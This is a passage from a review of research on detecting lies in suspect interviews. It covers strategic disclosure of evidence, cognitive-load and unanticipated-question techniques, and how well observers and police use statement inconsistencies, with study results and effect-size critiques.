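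In 2011, Hartwig and colleagues tested how the type of question affects contradictions with the evidence. They asked some suspects only for a free account, others only closed questions about specific facts, and a third group both. Overall, liars' statements were less consistent with the evidence than truth tellers'. The gap was smallest with the free account alone and largest with closed questions alone, which would be expected if liars leave incriminating facts out of a free account but deny them when asked directly. The free account is still useful because it lets an innocent suspect mention the umbrella before anyone asks, but a measure of contradictions captures little of that benefit.

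*Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence* (Granhag, Strömwall and colleagues, 2013) was the first test of the Evidence Framing Matrix. The researchers randomly assigned 195 participants to be guilty or innocent of a staged theft and to face one of three interviews. The interviewer disclosed the evidence early, late and all at once, or late and in steps of increasing strength and precision. Guilty and innocent participants differed significantly when the interviewer disclosed the evidence late, and they differed more when the interviewer did so in steps, especially in how far they contradicted the evidence.

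A related experiment with groups of three suspects gave a similar result. When the interviewer disclosed the evidence in steps, but not otherwise, the liars were significantly less consistent than the truth tellers, both with the evidence and within their own statements. Both late-disclosure methods also made members of lying groups contradict one another more than members of truthful groups did. Each suspect had to guess separately what the interviewer knew, and a story agreed on beforehand was little help with that.

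### What happens when suspects realise there is more evidence

Gradual disclosure could also backfire. Once a suspect learns that the interviewer had evidence about his earlier answers, he may guess that there is more and start keeping his story closer to the truth. The experiment with the fake bomb materials tested this.

Each of the three stops on the participants' route had produced three of the nine pieces of evidence. In the gradual condition, the interviewer asked about the first stop, disclosed the evidence for it, asked about the second stop, and so on. She disclosed all nine pieces at the end in the late condition and at the beginning in the early condition. Coders gave each participant one to three points per piece of evidence, with three for a complete contradiction, so totals could range from 9 to 27. Guilty participants averaged 19.08 and innocent ones 13.88 (*d* = 1.03).

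| Disclosure | Participants | *d* between guilty and innocent | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 30 | 1.61 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Gradual | 29 | 0.93 | 0.2 to 1.7 |
| Early | 27 | 0.65 | −0.1 to 1.4 |

The intervals, calculated from the effect sizes and the numbers of participants, overlap a great deal. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how well they separated guilty from innocent participants, so this experiment cannot show that late disclosure works better than gradual disclosure. The expected adaptation did not appear either. The gap seemed to be narrower with gradual disclosure because innocent participants became less consistent, not because guilty participants became more consistent.

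The result seems to conflict with that of Granhag and colleagues, but the interviewers in the two experiments divided the evidence differently. Granhag and colleagues' interviewer described the same evidence more and more precisely after the suspect had given an account of the matter. In the bomb experiment, the interviewer disclosed all the evidence for one stop before asking about the next. That warns suspects while they still have questions to answer, and it may also make innocent suspects anxious.

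Disclosing evidence does not always change what guilty suspects say. *What to reveal and what to conceal* examined whether disclosing evidence about the preparations for a crime would affect what guilty suspects said about the crime itself, and predicted that they would contradict the evidence less after disclosure. Instead, they talked about the preparations and withheld information about the central act whether or not the interviewer had disclosed anything. Guilty suspects may be willing to admit minor facts while still denying the most important one.

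In *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies* (Polman, Luther and colleagues, 2024), 101 participants played a thief in an interview by video call. The interviewer disclosed weak or strong evidence, either early or late. Participants contradicted both the evidence and themselves more when the interviewer disclosed it late. Late disclosure did not harm rapport with the interviewer, but it did not bring out more new information either.

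The strength of the evidence had no clear effect. This is hard to interpret, because the changes Polman and colleagues made to the evidence did not consistently alter how strong the participants thought it was. *The Influence of Evidence Disclosure Timing and Strength on Statement-Evidence Inconsistencies* (Polman, 2021), an earlier thesis on an experiment with the same design and number of participants, reported that strong evidence led to fewer contradictions than weak evidence when the interviewer disclosed it early. The theory predicts this, since liars have more reason to fit their story to evidence they cannot easily dispute. But Polman and colleagues do not treat it as a clear effect in the later article, so it is only a hint.

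Polman and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that liars contradict themselves more when interviewers disclose the evidence late. But all of the participants were guilty, so the experiment cannot show how well those contradictions distinguish liars from truth tellers.

### Using contradictions to obtain new information

Granhag and Timothy Luke based a technique on the suspect's tendency to adapt, and in 2018 they called it the shift-of-strategy approach. Its main purpose is to persuade guilty suspects to reveal things the interviewer does not yet know, and catching lies is secondary.

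The approach grew out of experiments by Serra Tekin and colleagues, in which a crime had three phases and the interviewer had evidence about only two. The interviewer asks about the first phase without disclosing the evidence, and the suspect contradicts it. She then points out the conflict and repeats the process for the second phase. By the third phase, the suspect has learned that she usually knows more than she first reveals, so he may admit things she could not have proved.

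In the first experiment, this method produced more contradictions and more new information than early disclosure. Later experiments showed that the result also depends on how the interviewer handles the contradictions. In 2016, Tekin and colleagues asked some suspects to explain their contradictions. The few who were reluctant then revealed less about the third phase than those who did explain.

May and colleagues compared a confrontational version of strategic evidence use with a gentler one, using 88 guilty participants. In the confrontational version, the interviewer pointed out contradictions and gave suspects no chance to comment. In the gentler version, she began by saying she was not assuming guilt, let suspects comment on each conflict and responded without judgment. Suspects contradicted the evidence more in both versions than when it was disclosed early, but only the gentler version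 produced significantly more new information than early disclosure. May and colleagues suggest that the gentler version kept suspects willing to defend their credibility while making them overestimate what the interviewer knew.

The shift-of-strategy approach builds on these findings. The interviewer avoids accusations, so that the suspect still thinks he can be believed. She discloses evidence in a way that makes her seem well informed, and she responds to contradictions to show the suspect that lying will not help him. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* (2022) tested two ways of responding to contradictions. Its 300 participants had all committed a staged act of espionage, such as stealing documents. In the Reactive version, the interviewer challenged even small contradictions straight away. In the Selective version, she challenged only serious ones, to avoid discouraging the suspect.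 With a third group, she asked direct questions and disclosed no evidence.

The Reactive version drew out more new information than direct questioning and led participants to change their strategy during the interview. The Selective version did not have the same clear advantage, which suggests that letting small lies pass may teach a suspect that lying works.

These experiments involved only guilty participants, so they provide little evidence about how to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. But they suggest that contradictions should become less useful as an interview goes on. A liar who has been caught twice may tell the truth about the third phase, or at least avoid claims the interviewer might be able to check, so a lack of further contradictions is poor evidence that he was honest all along.

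### How large is the effect?

*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* updates an earlier meta-analysis by Hartwig and colleagues. It found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually than when they disclosed it early. The review compared gradual disclosure with the other methods only for guilty suspects, so it does not show whether gradual disclosure is the best way to tell them from innocent ones.

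Estimates of the difference between guilty and innocent suspects vary widely. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight SUE studies with an effect size of 1.06. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* cites a later estimate by Laure Brimbal and Luke of 1.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 2.32, for suspects who faced a SUE interview. The pooled figure of 1.38 for statement-evidence inconsistency lies between the two. A judge who made perfect use of the cue would be right about 70% of the time if the effect were 1.06 and about 82% if it were 1.83, by the formula Φ(*g*/2).

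Selective publication could account for the small-study effects that the 2021 meta-analysis warns about, and it would inflate the published estimates. Suppose that the true effect is 0.8, and that journals publish only studies with a significant difference in the expected direction. The published results would then look roughly like this:

| People in each group | Smallest significant effect | Chance of a significant result | Average published effect |
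|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 56% | 1.1 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 86% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.28 | over 99% | 0.8 |

Many experiments on SUE are in the upper part of this range. The bomb experiment had about 15 guilty and 15 innocent participants for each interview method, and Granhag and colleagues' experiment had about 32 of each. A true effect of 0.8, combined with a preference for publishing significant results, could therefore produce an average of 1.06. The best achievable accuracy would then be 66% instead of 70%. Confidence intervals don't correct for this, because they account for chance variation in the studies a meta-analysis includes, not for missing unpublished studies.

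Selective publication on this scale would not by itself raise an effect from 0.8 to 1.83, though, and it could not easily produce the whole difference if the cue were worthless. In that case, only about one study in 40 would find a significant difference in the expected direction by chance, so eight such studies would imply more than 300 unpublished failures. Researchers could produce eight with fewer failures by trying several analyses and reporting the best one, but the difference has also appeared with adults, with 12- to 14-year-olds and with several kinds of staged crime. The evidence for the effect's direction is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size.

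Small studies may also report larger effects for legitimate reasons. Researchers who run only a few interviews may train their interviewers more carefully or choose evidence that guilty participants are especially likely to deny. Part of the pattern can also come from how effect sizes are calculated. The margin of error grows with the effect, so studies with large effects look less precise than others with the same number of participants. A meta-analyst cannot tell from the pattern alone how much to subtract from the average effect.

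Independent replications are scarce. Vrij and colleagues, who include Granhag, note that most research on SUE comes from the laboratories of Granhag and Hartwig. They also note that interviewers in SUE experiments always have usable evidence. A detective whose only evidence is a blurred recording, or a log that the suspect knows about, should expect a smaller difference than any of these estimates suggest.

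## Cognitive load, unanticipated questions and repeated interviews

A detective without evidence cannot use the Strategic Use of Evidence technique. If she has neither the door log nor the fingerprints, only Martin's and Ruth's word that they spent Tuesday evening at the café, she can still question them in ways that make a false story harder to keep consistent. Psychologists call these methods the cognitive approach. The meta-analysis *A cognitive approach to lie detection* divides it into three techniques: imposing cognitive load (making the interview more mentally demanding), asking unexpected questions, and encouraging people to say more. Some researchers also change the form of the answer, for example by asking for a drawing after a spoken account.

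Interviewers often combine these methods, so a difference between liars and truth tellers may have several causes. To find out whether one method makes liars inconsistent, researchers have to question both groups with and without it and check whether it widens the gap in consistency, which few experiments do.

### Why each method should disturb a rehearsed story

A liar who repeats a prepared story has to remember what he said before and check each new answer against it. If the interviewer also makes him tell the story backwards or answer instantly, he may have too little attention left for the checking. Hudson, Vrij and colleagues point out in *The devil is in the detail* that liars also tend to rehearse a story in one direction only. Truth tellers find the extra task hard too, but they can rely on their memory of the event. The added load should therefore damage false accounts more than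 true ones.

Unanticipated questions target details that a liar hasn't prepared. The detective could ask Martin and Ruth separately who finished eating first, or where the nearest other customers sat. If they invented the meal, they probably never discussed these details, and their answers will agree only by luck. If they really ate together, they can both answer from memory of the same meal. This works less directly on a liar who is alone, because he can invent any answer he likes and contradicts himself only if the interviewer repeats the question after he has forgotten what he said.

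Changing the form of the answer should work even on a single liar in a single interview. Martin may have memorised the sentence "we sat by the window", but to draw the café he has to decide where the window is in relation to the door, the counter and the other tables. Somebody who was there can draw from the same memory that produced the sentence, while a liar has to invent a layout and may put the counter somewhere that contradicts what he said earlier. Honest people can also draw badly or forget a layout, so the method suits places they had some reason to notice.

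None of this helps much against a liar who describes a real memory but changes the date. If Martin ate at the café on Monday and says it was on Tuesday, he can answer questions about the room and draw it as well as an honest customer could.

### Telling the story backwards

Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2007), in *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection*, tested the effect of asking 80 students to tell a story in normal or reverse order. Forty played Connect 4 with a partner while one person came in to wipe the blackboard and another came in to look for a wallet. The other 40 took £10 from the wallet and then claimed to have been playing, after reading a description of what had happened during the game. A police officer asked half of each group to tell the story in normal order and the other half in reverse.

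Coders measured 16 features of speech and movement. When people told the story in the normal order, liars differed from truth tellers on only one feature, moving their hands and fingers less. When people told it backwards, the groups differed on eight. For example, truth tellers mentioned an average of 9.0 things they had heard, and liars mentioned 5.4. Liars also spoke more slowly, at 142 words a minute compared with 164 for truth tellers, and made more speech errors.

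Consistency was not among the 16 features. Each student told the story once, in answer to a single question, so there was no second account to compare it with. The experiment shows that telling a story backwards changes how liars talk and move, but it did not test whether it makes them contradict themselves.

Vrij and colleagues then showed some of the recordings to 55 police officers. The officers judged 58% of the reverse-order interviews correctly and 46% of the normal-order ones, mostly because they recognized more of the lies (60% against 42%). Each officer saw only 12 interviews, and those who saw the normal-order ones did worse than the 54% people usually achieve. Compared with that usual rate, 58% is a small improvement.

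Hudson and colleagues tested the effect on consistency directly. Their 160 participants chose either to watch a short nature documentary and tell the truth about it or to steal a USB stick and lie. Everyone gave an account, took a short break and gave it again, either in chronological order or in reverse. Some had the same interviewer both times, while others had a new one for the second account, on the theory that liars would try less hard to stay consistent with someone who hadn't heard the first.

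Neither change did much to make liars inconsistent. Liars and truth tellers repeated and dropped similar numbers of details, but truth tellers added more, so the liars' accounts were slightly more consistent overall. According to Dianiska and Meissner's summary of the same experiment, telling the story backwards led truth tellers as well as liars to drop more details and repeat fewer.

In Dianiska and Meissner's scavenger-hunt experiment, students told their stories backwards only in the first interview. They had expected this to cause more omissions a week later, but the follow-up questions did so instead. The article's text gives averages of 20.2 omissions after follow-up questions and 4.8 after reverse order, while its table gives about 16 and 9, but both show more omissions after follow-up questions.

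The more important result for judging honesty is that the interview technique made no significant difference to the gap between true and false stories in the details students repeated, dropped or added. The pandemic ended the experiment early, leaving 99 usable participants instead of the planned 144, so the study could have missed a small effect. Nobody was asked for a reverse-order account in the second interview, so the study also cannot show what happens when an interviewer makes that request unexpectedly then.

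At the end, the students told the truth about both of the areas they had really visited. Of the key details they gave, 46% were accurate for the area they had described honestly all along, compared with 33% for the area they had concealed by lying, perhaps because they had not rehearsed describing it. A suspect who abandons a false story may therefore get details wrong when telling the truth, and an interviewer may take the mistakes for more lies.

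### A failed replication and the defenders' reply

Asking people to tell their story in reverse order once had better support. One of the few high diagnostic values for inconsistency as a sign of lying came from *Imposing cognitive load to elicit cues to deceit* (2012), in which Vrij, Leal and colleagues asked 31 professionals to describe a route truthfully and deceptively, both forward and in reverse. A second experiment tested whether observers could use the differences between the truthful and deceptive descriptions.

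Brimbal, Jones and Quinby (2025), in *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?*, repeated and extended both experiments in a registered replication, which means they committed to a plan before collecting the data. They found no support for the technique.

Vrij and Leal (2025), in *From imposing cognitive load to exploiting different strategies*, replied that the comparison was not entirely fair because participants in the replication were less motivated, and truth tellers who make little effort give short accounts that sound like a liar's. They added that the observers took part online and nobody checked whether they were paying attention. But they described their 2012 effects as rather weak and agreed that interviewers should not use reverse order to impose load. They also do not recommend making suspects keep eye contact or remember a car's number plate while talking, both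 of which they had tried.

The researchers still believe in the principle, and say they came closest to a practical method with pairs of suspects. The interviewer questions both together, interrupts one and tells the other to continue. Truthful pairs carried on more smoothly, while lying pairs waited longer and more often repeated their partner's last words. Observers told to look for these signs were right 76.7% of the time. But a pause or a repeated phrase is not a contradiction, so this result does not show that load makes liars inconsistent.

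Vrij and Leal now use reverse order for a different purpose, to help truth tellers remember more, as a change of instructions did for Gilbert and Fisher's students. Liars prefer to keep their stories simple and add less. If the technique works this way, it should make honest accounts less consistent, because truth tellers will add details that were missing from their earlier accounts. Hudson and colleagues' truth tellers did add more details than their liars, though not specifically because of reverse order. An interviewer who asks for the story backwards and then treats every change as suspicious would be penalising people for remembering more, which the technique is meant to help them do.

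### Does extra load affect liars more?

All these techniques rest on the hypothesis that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so any extra task should impair liars more. Vrij and colleagues gave six reasons in 2007 why lying might take more effort. A liar has to invent the lie, control his own behaviour, watch whether the interviewer believes him, remind himself to keep acting, and hold back the truth. Lying also takes deliberate effort, whereas the truth tends to come to mind automatically.

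These reasons do not always apply. Vrij and colleagues acknowledge that someone who does not care about being believed has little reason to watch the interviewer, and that an honest person may have to think harder than a liar if the event was long ago or unremarkable. Researchers in a laboratory can reduce both problems by offering a reward and holding the interview within minutes of the event. But a detective who asks Martin about an ordinary meal three months ago cannot assume that telling the truth is easier than lying.

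Experiments on reaction times give the hypothesis little support. In 2018, Verschuere and Köbis pooled 21 studies in which people did a second task, such as arithmetic, while lying or telling the truth. Without the second task, people took 1.45 standard deviations longer to lie than to tell the truth. With it, the difference fell to 1.28, because the task slowed honest answers. Verschuere and Köbis suggest that load interferes with retrieving the truth. In *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load*, Brennan and Hutchison (2026) found that reaction times were related to how accurately lies could be detected, but that load was not related to any of the variables they measured. These experiments measured how quickly people answered, so they are evidence about the theory but not directly about consistency.

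David Neequaye raised a more basic objection in *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (2022). He reviewed 24 publications to see how researchers get from the claim that lying is demanding to the prediction that extra load will expose lies. He found that they recycle the same justifications but do not use them systematically. As a result, the hypothesis has not been put to severe tests, which it would probably fail if it were false. No single justification stands out as the one to test, and the justifications are too ambiguous to settle what a severe test would be.

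In the 2007 experiment, for example, Vrij and colleagues predicted that liars would blink less and move their legs less, especially when telling the story backwards, because people who are thinking hard tend to keep still. Instead, the liars who told it backwards blinked more and moved their legs more than the truth tellers. The researchers attributed this to nervousness, which is plausible. But if fewer movements would have supported the hypothesis and more movements do not count against it, those measurements hardly tested it.

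A second article, *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (Neequaye, 2023), examined seven of the justifications, including the idea that liars must suppress the truth. Neequaye concluded that their theoretical soundness varies and is unknown, so nobody can tell how close to the truth the hypothesis is. Vrij and Leal's reply to the failed replication does not address this criticism. They attribute the failure partly to low motivation, and the 2007 article did list motivation among the hypothesis's conditions. Their explanation may be correct, but it will be convincing only if researchers specify in advance how motivated participants must be and then repeat the experiment.

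Neequaye's criticism does not show that the hypothesis is false, and it applies less to the other two methods. For example, the prediction that two people will disagree about something they never discussed does not depend on lying being tiring.

### Asking pairs what they have not prepared

Liars who work together prepare for questions. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) describes an Al Qaeda training manual that police in Manchester found in 2000. The manual tells members of a group to practise their answers to a list of expected questions, and to keep to the cover story even when interrogators show them evidence. Truthful groups seldom do anything similar. At most, they remind one another of what happened.

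In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Vrij, Leal and colleagues tested whether unexpected questions would distinguish lying pairs from truthful ones. The pairs had either eaten lunch together in a restaurant or only pretended to, and an interviewer questioned each person alone. He began with typical opening questions, then asked about the layout of the restaurant and the order of events, and finally asked each person to draw the room. The researchers predicted that lying pairs would agree less than truthful pairs, but only on the unexpected questions.

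The results supported the prediction. Vrij and colleagues could correctly classify up to 80% of liars and truth tellers by how well partners agreed on the unanticipated questions, and the drawings worked particularly well. Comparing the two kinds of question strengthens the experiment, because if the lying pairs had just been careless or badly motivated, they should have disagreed on the expected questions too.

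The 80% figure is the best result from several measures, and a classification rule usually does worse on new people than on the people whose answers were used to create it. Even so, the finding helps explain why comparisons of partners' accounts have given mixed results. Lying adults can agree more than truthful ones about the parts of the story they rehearsed and less about the seating plan, so a study that averages over both kinds of question could find no difference.

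The interviewer still has to choose questions that an honest couple can answer. Two honest diners will probably agree about whether they sat by the window, but not about how many lamps were on the wall. CREST's *Interview Tactics*, a guide for practitioners, recommends spatial questions for finding contradictions between people interviewed separately. Interviewers can also make a question hard to anticipate by changing its perspective. In *Sorting the liars from the truth tellers*, interviewers paired predictable questions with others on the same themes that required people to shift their viewpoint in time or space.

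With a single suspect, researchers have mostly used unanticipated questions to look for differences in detail rather than contradictions. CREST cites a study in which liars gave more detail than truth tellers about outcomes but less about process. This effect does not always appear. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, liars planned to install a virus on a networked computer and truth tellers planned to install presentation software. Someone intercepted them first and asked about their plans. Unanticipated questions produced longer answers, but neither human coders nor automated analysis found any evidence that liars and truth tellers differed in plausibility or detail.

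### From words to a drawing

Leins and colleagues developed a way to look for contradictions within one person's answers. In the first of two experiments published in 2011, 80 students told the truth or lied about having had lunch. They sketched the restaurant and then answered questions about where objects in it were. Raters judged liars' sketches and answers to be less consistent with each other than truth tellers' were, and these ratings correctly classified up to 80% of truth tellers and 70% of liars. At those rates, 70% of liars and 20% of truth tellers would be classified as lying, a ratio of 3.5 to 1.

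In the second experiment, 34 students told the truth or lied about doing a series of tasks in a room. This time the questions came before the sketch, and coders calculated the proportion of details that matched. Up to 100% of truth tellers and 77% of liars could be classified correctly. The 100% figure is uncertain because the sample was small. If 17 of the students were truth tellers, a method that misclassified 16% of honest people would still have about a one in 20 chance of misclassifying none of them.

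Everyone in these two experiments both answered questions and drew, so neither experiment can show that the change of form was responsible for the results. Leins and colleagues tested this in a 2012 experiment. Participants described their activities either in words, with a free account followed by specific questions, or by sketching the room and as many objects in it as they could. Ten minutes later, they reported again, some in the same form and some in the other. When the researchers compared contradictory details with consistent ones, liars were less consistent than truth tellers, and liars were even less consistent when the form had changed.

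Dianiska and Meissner report a difference in consistency of *f* = 0.31. For two equal groups, that corresponds to an effect size *d* of about 0.62. A judge who used this difference perfectly would be right about 62% of the time, by the formula Φ(*d*/2).

The 2012 experiment does not fully separate the effect of changing the form of the answer from the effect of surprise. Somebody who speaks first and then has to draw faces a new demand, unlike somebody who draws twice. Still, a surprising request can lead a liar to contradict himself only if he has already committed himself on the same matter, which the first account makes him do. A detective would therefore ask Martin where the door and the counter were before asking him to draw them.

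### The same questions a week later

Liars who are interviewed repeatedly are usually about as consistent as truth tellers. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016) argued that earlier experiments had made it easy for liars to repeat their answers, because the questions concerned central matters that liars could expect and the participants knew there would be more interviews. Masip and colleagues removed these advantages and told everyone to answer quickly.

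Forty-eight criminology students took part. The 24 innocent ones spent a few minutes each on four tasks in an office, which were playing Tetris, doing arithmetic, looking up "dinosaur" in Wikipedia and watching part of a documentary. The 24 guilty ones stole a wallet and had to claim that they had been doing those tasks. To prepare their alibi, they could ask the experimenter anything about what the innocent students had done. They asked 215 questions, of which 197 concerned central matters and only five peripheral ones, such as what was on the walls.

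The interviewer then asked each student eight central and eight peripheral questions, all with short answers, and timed the replies. A week later, a different interviewer asked the same questions without warning. The innocent students gave the same answer both times to 89% of the questions, and the guilty students to 71%.

| Type of question | Innocent: answers that changed | Guilty: answers that changed | Ratio | Effect size |
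|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 7% | 33% | 4.7 | 1.41 |
| Peripheral | 14% | 24% | 1.7 | 0.55 |

Masip and colleagues had predicted the opposite, a larger gap on peripheral questions. They suggest that making up an answer under pressure can fix it in the liar's memory, so that he repeats it a week later. Being surprised by a question may also make the moment memorable. Unanticipated questions may therefore work better on two liars who cannot hear each other's invented answers than on one liar who only has to remember his own.

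A single changed answer is weak evidence of lying in an interview like this, because at the average rates even an innocent student would change about two of 16 answers, while a guilty one would change between four and five. Classifying students by their proportion of consistent answers correctly identified 71% of truth tellers and 67% of liars.

Evasive answers were more revealing. The guilty students said "I don't know", or something equally empty, in reply to 28% of questions, against 6% for the innocent ones, and this measure classified 87.5% of each group correctly. The first measure had counted students as consistent if they said "I don't know" on both occasions, so Masip and colleagues made a new score that gave credit only for repeating an answer with some content. It correctly classified 23 of the 24 innocent students and 22 of the 24 guilty ones, but much of its success comes from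 the liars' failure to answer rather than their contradictions. A truthful suspect who is frightened or forgetful would also do badly on it.

The most successful measure was whether the answers were correct. Innocent students got 84% right and guilty ones 33%, and the two groups' scores did not overlap. An interviewer can use this measure only if she knows the facts of the alibi, because she is comparing the suspect's statement with evidence. A detective who has no evidence about the theft could still visit the café, or find out what was on its television that evening, before she questions Martin.

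The experiment shows that liars can be less consistent than truth tellers across repeated interviews, but not why. It combined specific questions, a week's delay, a lack of warning and time pressure. Every student answered under time pressure, so its contribution can't be measured. Walczyk's method, which also produced large differences, requires fast answers too. The liars' ignorance may matter more than any of these features, since they were describing a room they had never seen, based on about nine questions each.

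### Which methods make liars inconsistent?

The evidence is strongest for asking pairs of suspects unanticipated questions, because the same liars agreed with each other less than truth tellers did on those questions but not on the expected ones. The evidence for changing the form of the answer is also reasonably direct, although it rests mainly on one comparison. The evidence for asking a single suspect unanticipated questions is weaker, because Masip and colleagues found a smaller difference between liars and truth tellers on the peripheral questions that liars had failed to prepare for.

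Asking people to tell their story in reverse order has changed how much liars say and how they speak and move, but the experiments that compared two full accounts found little or no extra inconsistency in liars. Testing whether requiring quick answers makes liars more inconsistent would take a comparison with unhurried interviews, which is missing.

Even the favourable results need independent confirmation. Vrij was an author of both the 2009 restaurant experiment and the 2011 drawing experiments, so the support for the two most promising methods comes from overlapping groups of researchers. In the drawing experiments, students described a place they had just been in or had just invented. An honest suspect drawing a café from memory several weeks later will make more mistakes, and those experiments do not show how many.

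## Whether observers make use of the inconsistencies

Some interview methods lead liars to contradict the evidence, their partners or themselves more often than truth tellers do. This helps an investigator only if whoever judges the suspect notices the contradictions and knows how strongly they indicate lying. In most experiments, people have not done this well without help, even though most people already regard contradictions as a sign of lying.

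### What people believe

Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people whether liars show each of 17 verbal features, such as detail, more or less than truth tellers do. People agreed most about inconsistencies, with 76% saying that liars show more and 6% saying that they show fewer. The next most popular sign of lying was spontaneous correction, which 60% associated with liars, although earlier research suggests that truth tellers correct themselves more.

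Police officers hold similar views. Deeb, Vrij and colleagues report in *Police Officers' Perceptions of Statement Inconsistency* that up to 87% of officers in earlier surveys considered inconsistency a sign of deception. They put more specific questions to 71 officers in Australia, Britain and Canada, who had interviewed suspects for almost 17 years on average. Of these, 62% had received no training in using inconsistency to detect lies.

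The officers said they looked for contradictions more than for omissions, additions or repetitions. They linked contradictions and omissions with lying, and repetitions and additions with honesty. They relied most on conflicts between a statement and the evidence, which they also found easiest to assess. They were least likely to look for conflicts within a single statement. Deeb (2017) attributes this to their belief that liars try hardest to avoid such conflicts, at least until an interviewer confronts them with evidence.

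Much of this agrees with the research. Conflicts with the evidence generally separate liars from truth tellers better than other kinds of inconsistency, although some interview methods make the other kinds more informative. Honest people do often add details later, but they often drop details too, so officers who distrust omissions may suspect honest people. The more experienced officers were less inclined to treat repetition as a sign of honesty (*r* = −.31), a caution that the repeat-versus-reconstruct hypothesis supports. The sample may be unusual, however, because only 10% of the Australian officers whom Deeb and colleagues invited took part.

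Someone with sensible beliefs about consistency can still misjudge how consistent a statement is. In *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder*, Hudson, Vrij and colleagues (2020) asked 285 people about their beliefs and then had them rate true and false statements for consistency, detail and other cues. Expert coders rated the same statements. The participants' impressions of consistency influenced whom they believed but were mostly inaccurate, and the participants understood consistency differently from the coders. For example, a reader might call two accounts consistent because they tell the same general story, while a coder counts every detail missing from the second.

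Bogaard and colleagues also tested whether people with more accurate beliefs make better judgments. Each participant judged eight statements, half of them lies, about an unpleasant event such as an accident or a crime. Participants judged 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies correctly, an average of 49%, which is about what guessing would achieve. Whether they watched a video, listened to a recording or read a transcript made no significant difference.

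Participants with more correct beliefs about the 17 cues rated true statements as slightly more credible (*r* = .14), but the relationship accounts for only about 2% of the variation in those ratings. For lies, there was no relationship. In statements lasting about a minute and a half, speakers answered three open questions about an event they had chosen. Liars therefore had little occasion to contradict themselves, and observers who knew that contradictions matter may have had few to notice.

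### Wrong cues or weak cues?

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond tested whether observers rely on the wrong cues or have only weak ones to go on. They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge things they cannot see directly, as when a doctor infers from symptoms how likely a patient is to have cancer. Each cue has one correlation with the truth and another with the judge's verdict. Comparing the two shows whether the judge relies on the cues that predict the truth.

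In a simplified form, the model gives

correlation between verdicts and truth ≈ *M* × *C* × *S*

where *M* is how closely the judge's use of the cues matches the best possible use of them, *C* is how well the cues predict lying when someone uses them in the best way, and *S* is how well the cues predict the judge's own verdicts. The full equation has a further term for anything these predictions miss. If half of the statements are lies and the judge calls half of them lies, accuracy is 50% plus half of the correlation.

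Suppose, as an invented example, that *M* is .9, *C* is .3 and *S* is .7. The correlation is about .19, and the judge is right 59.5% of the time. Teaching the judge to use the cues perfectly would raise *M* to 1 and accuracy to 60.5%. Doubling the strength of the cues would raise accuracy to about 69%. Training the judge to use the cues better can therefore add little when *M* is already high.

Hartwig and Bond concluded that observers largely rely on the right cues. In 153 samples, they measured how strongly 66 cues were related to observers' judgments. Observers tended to disbelieve speakers who seemed incompetent (*r* = .59) or ambivalent (*r* = .49). Eye contact was only weakly related to their judgments (*r* = −.15), even though people commonly say that liars look away. The cues that predicted disbelief were largely the ones that predicted actual lying, with correlations of .59 and .72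 between the two sets in separate analyses. A final lens model analysis found a very strong match.

On this evidence, people seldom rely on the wrong cues, and their intuitions are better than the beliefs they report. Hartwig and Bond therefore recommend increasing the differences between how liars and truth tellers behave, which they expect to help more than telling observers what to look for.

The match can be good across dozens of cues but poor for consistency, and the inaccurate impressions that Hudson and colleagues found suggest that consistency may be such an exception. Interviews that strengthen this cue can test whether weak cues are the main problem. If they are, untrained observers should judge much better once liars start contradicting the evidence.

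### Watching a strategic interview

Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this by having 116 observers judge interviews with 58 suspects in the staged wallet theft. Observers were right 61.7% of the time when the interviewer disclosed the evidence late, compared with 42.9% when it was disclosed early. With late disclosure, they recognised 67.6% of the lies and, according to Lingwood and Bull (2013) in *Interviewing young adolescent suspects*, 53.6% of the truths.

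The result supports Hartwig and Bond's recommendation, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. If each observer judged one interview, the difference of 19 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points. Observers who saw early disclosure were also less accurate than the usual 54%, and those who saw late disclosure were only about eight points above it.

Lingwood and Bull also describe a 2010 experiment by Clemens and colleagues with suspects aged 12 to 14. Observers were 55% accurate with early disclosure and 63% accurate with late disclosure. This time, the observers who saw late disclosure were better at recognising truths than lies, so the technique does not always help most with lies.

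Lingwood and Bull describe another experiment, in which participants played a game as either builders, who constructed part of an Olympic stadium, or terrorists, who built it in order to blow it up. Experienced police officers then judged recordings of interviews with the players. The officers did best when the interviewer had disclosed the evidence gradually.

### Conducting the interview

An interviewer knows the evidence from the beginning and can choose questions that test a suspect's story against it. Observers may learn the evidence only when the interviewer discloses it, and then have to remember what the suspect said earlier. But an interviewer has to think of the next question while listening to the answer.

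The best-known result for interviewers comes from a 2006 experiment in which Hartwig and colleagues trained half of 82 police trainees to use SUE. The trained interviewers judged 85.4% of their suspects correctly (35 of 41), compared with 56.1% (23 of 41) for the untrained ones. Training raised accuracy on truths from 57% to 85%, as well as on lies from 55% to 86% (figures reported by Lingwood and Bull), so it did more than make the interviewers suspicious.

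Training may have helped the interviewers draw out more contradictions, recognise what they meant, or both. The experiment cannot show which, because the same people asked the questions and made the judgments. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing observers recordings of trained and untrained interviewers, and telling only some of the observers which cues to look for.

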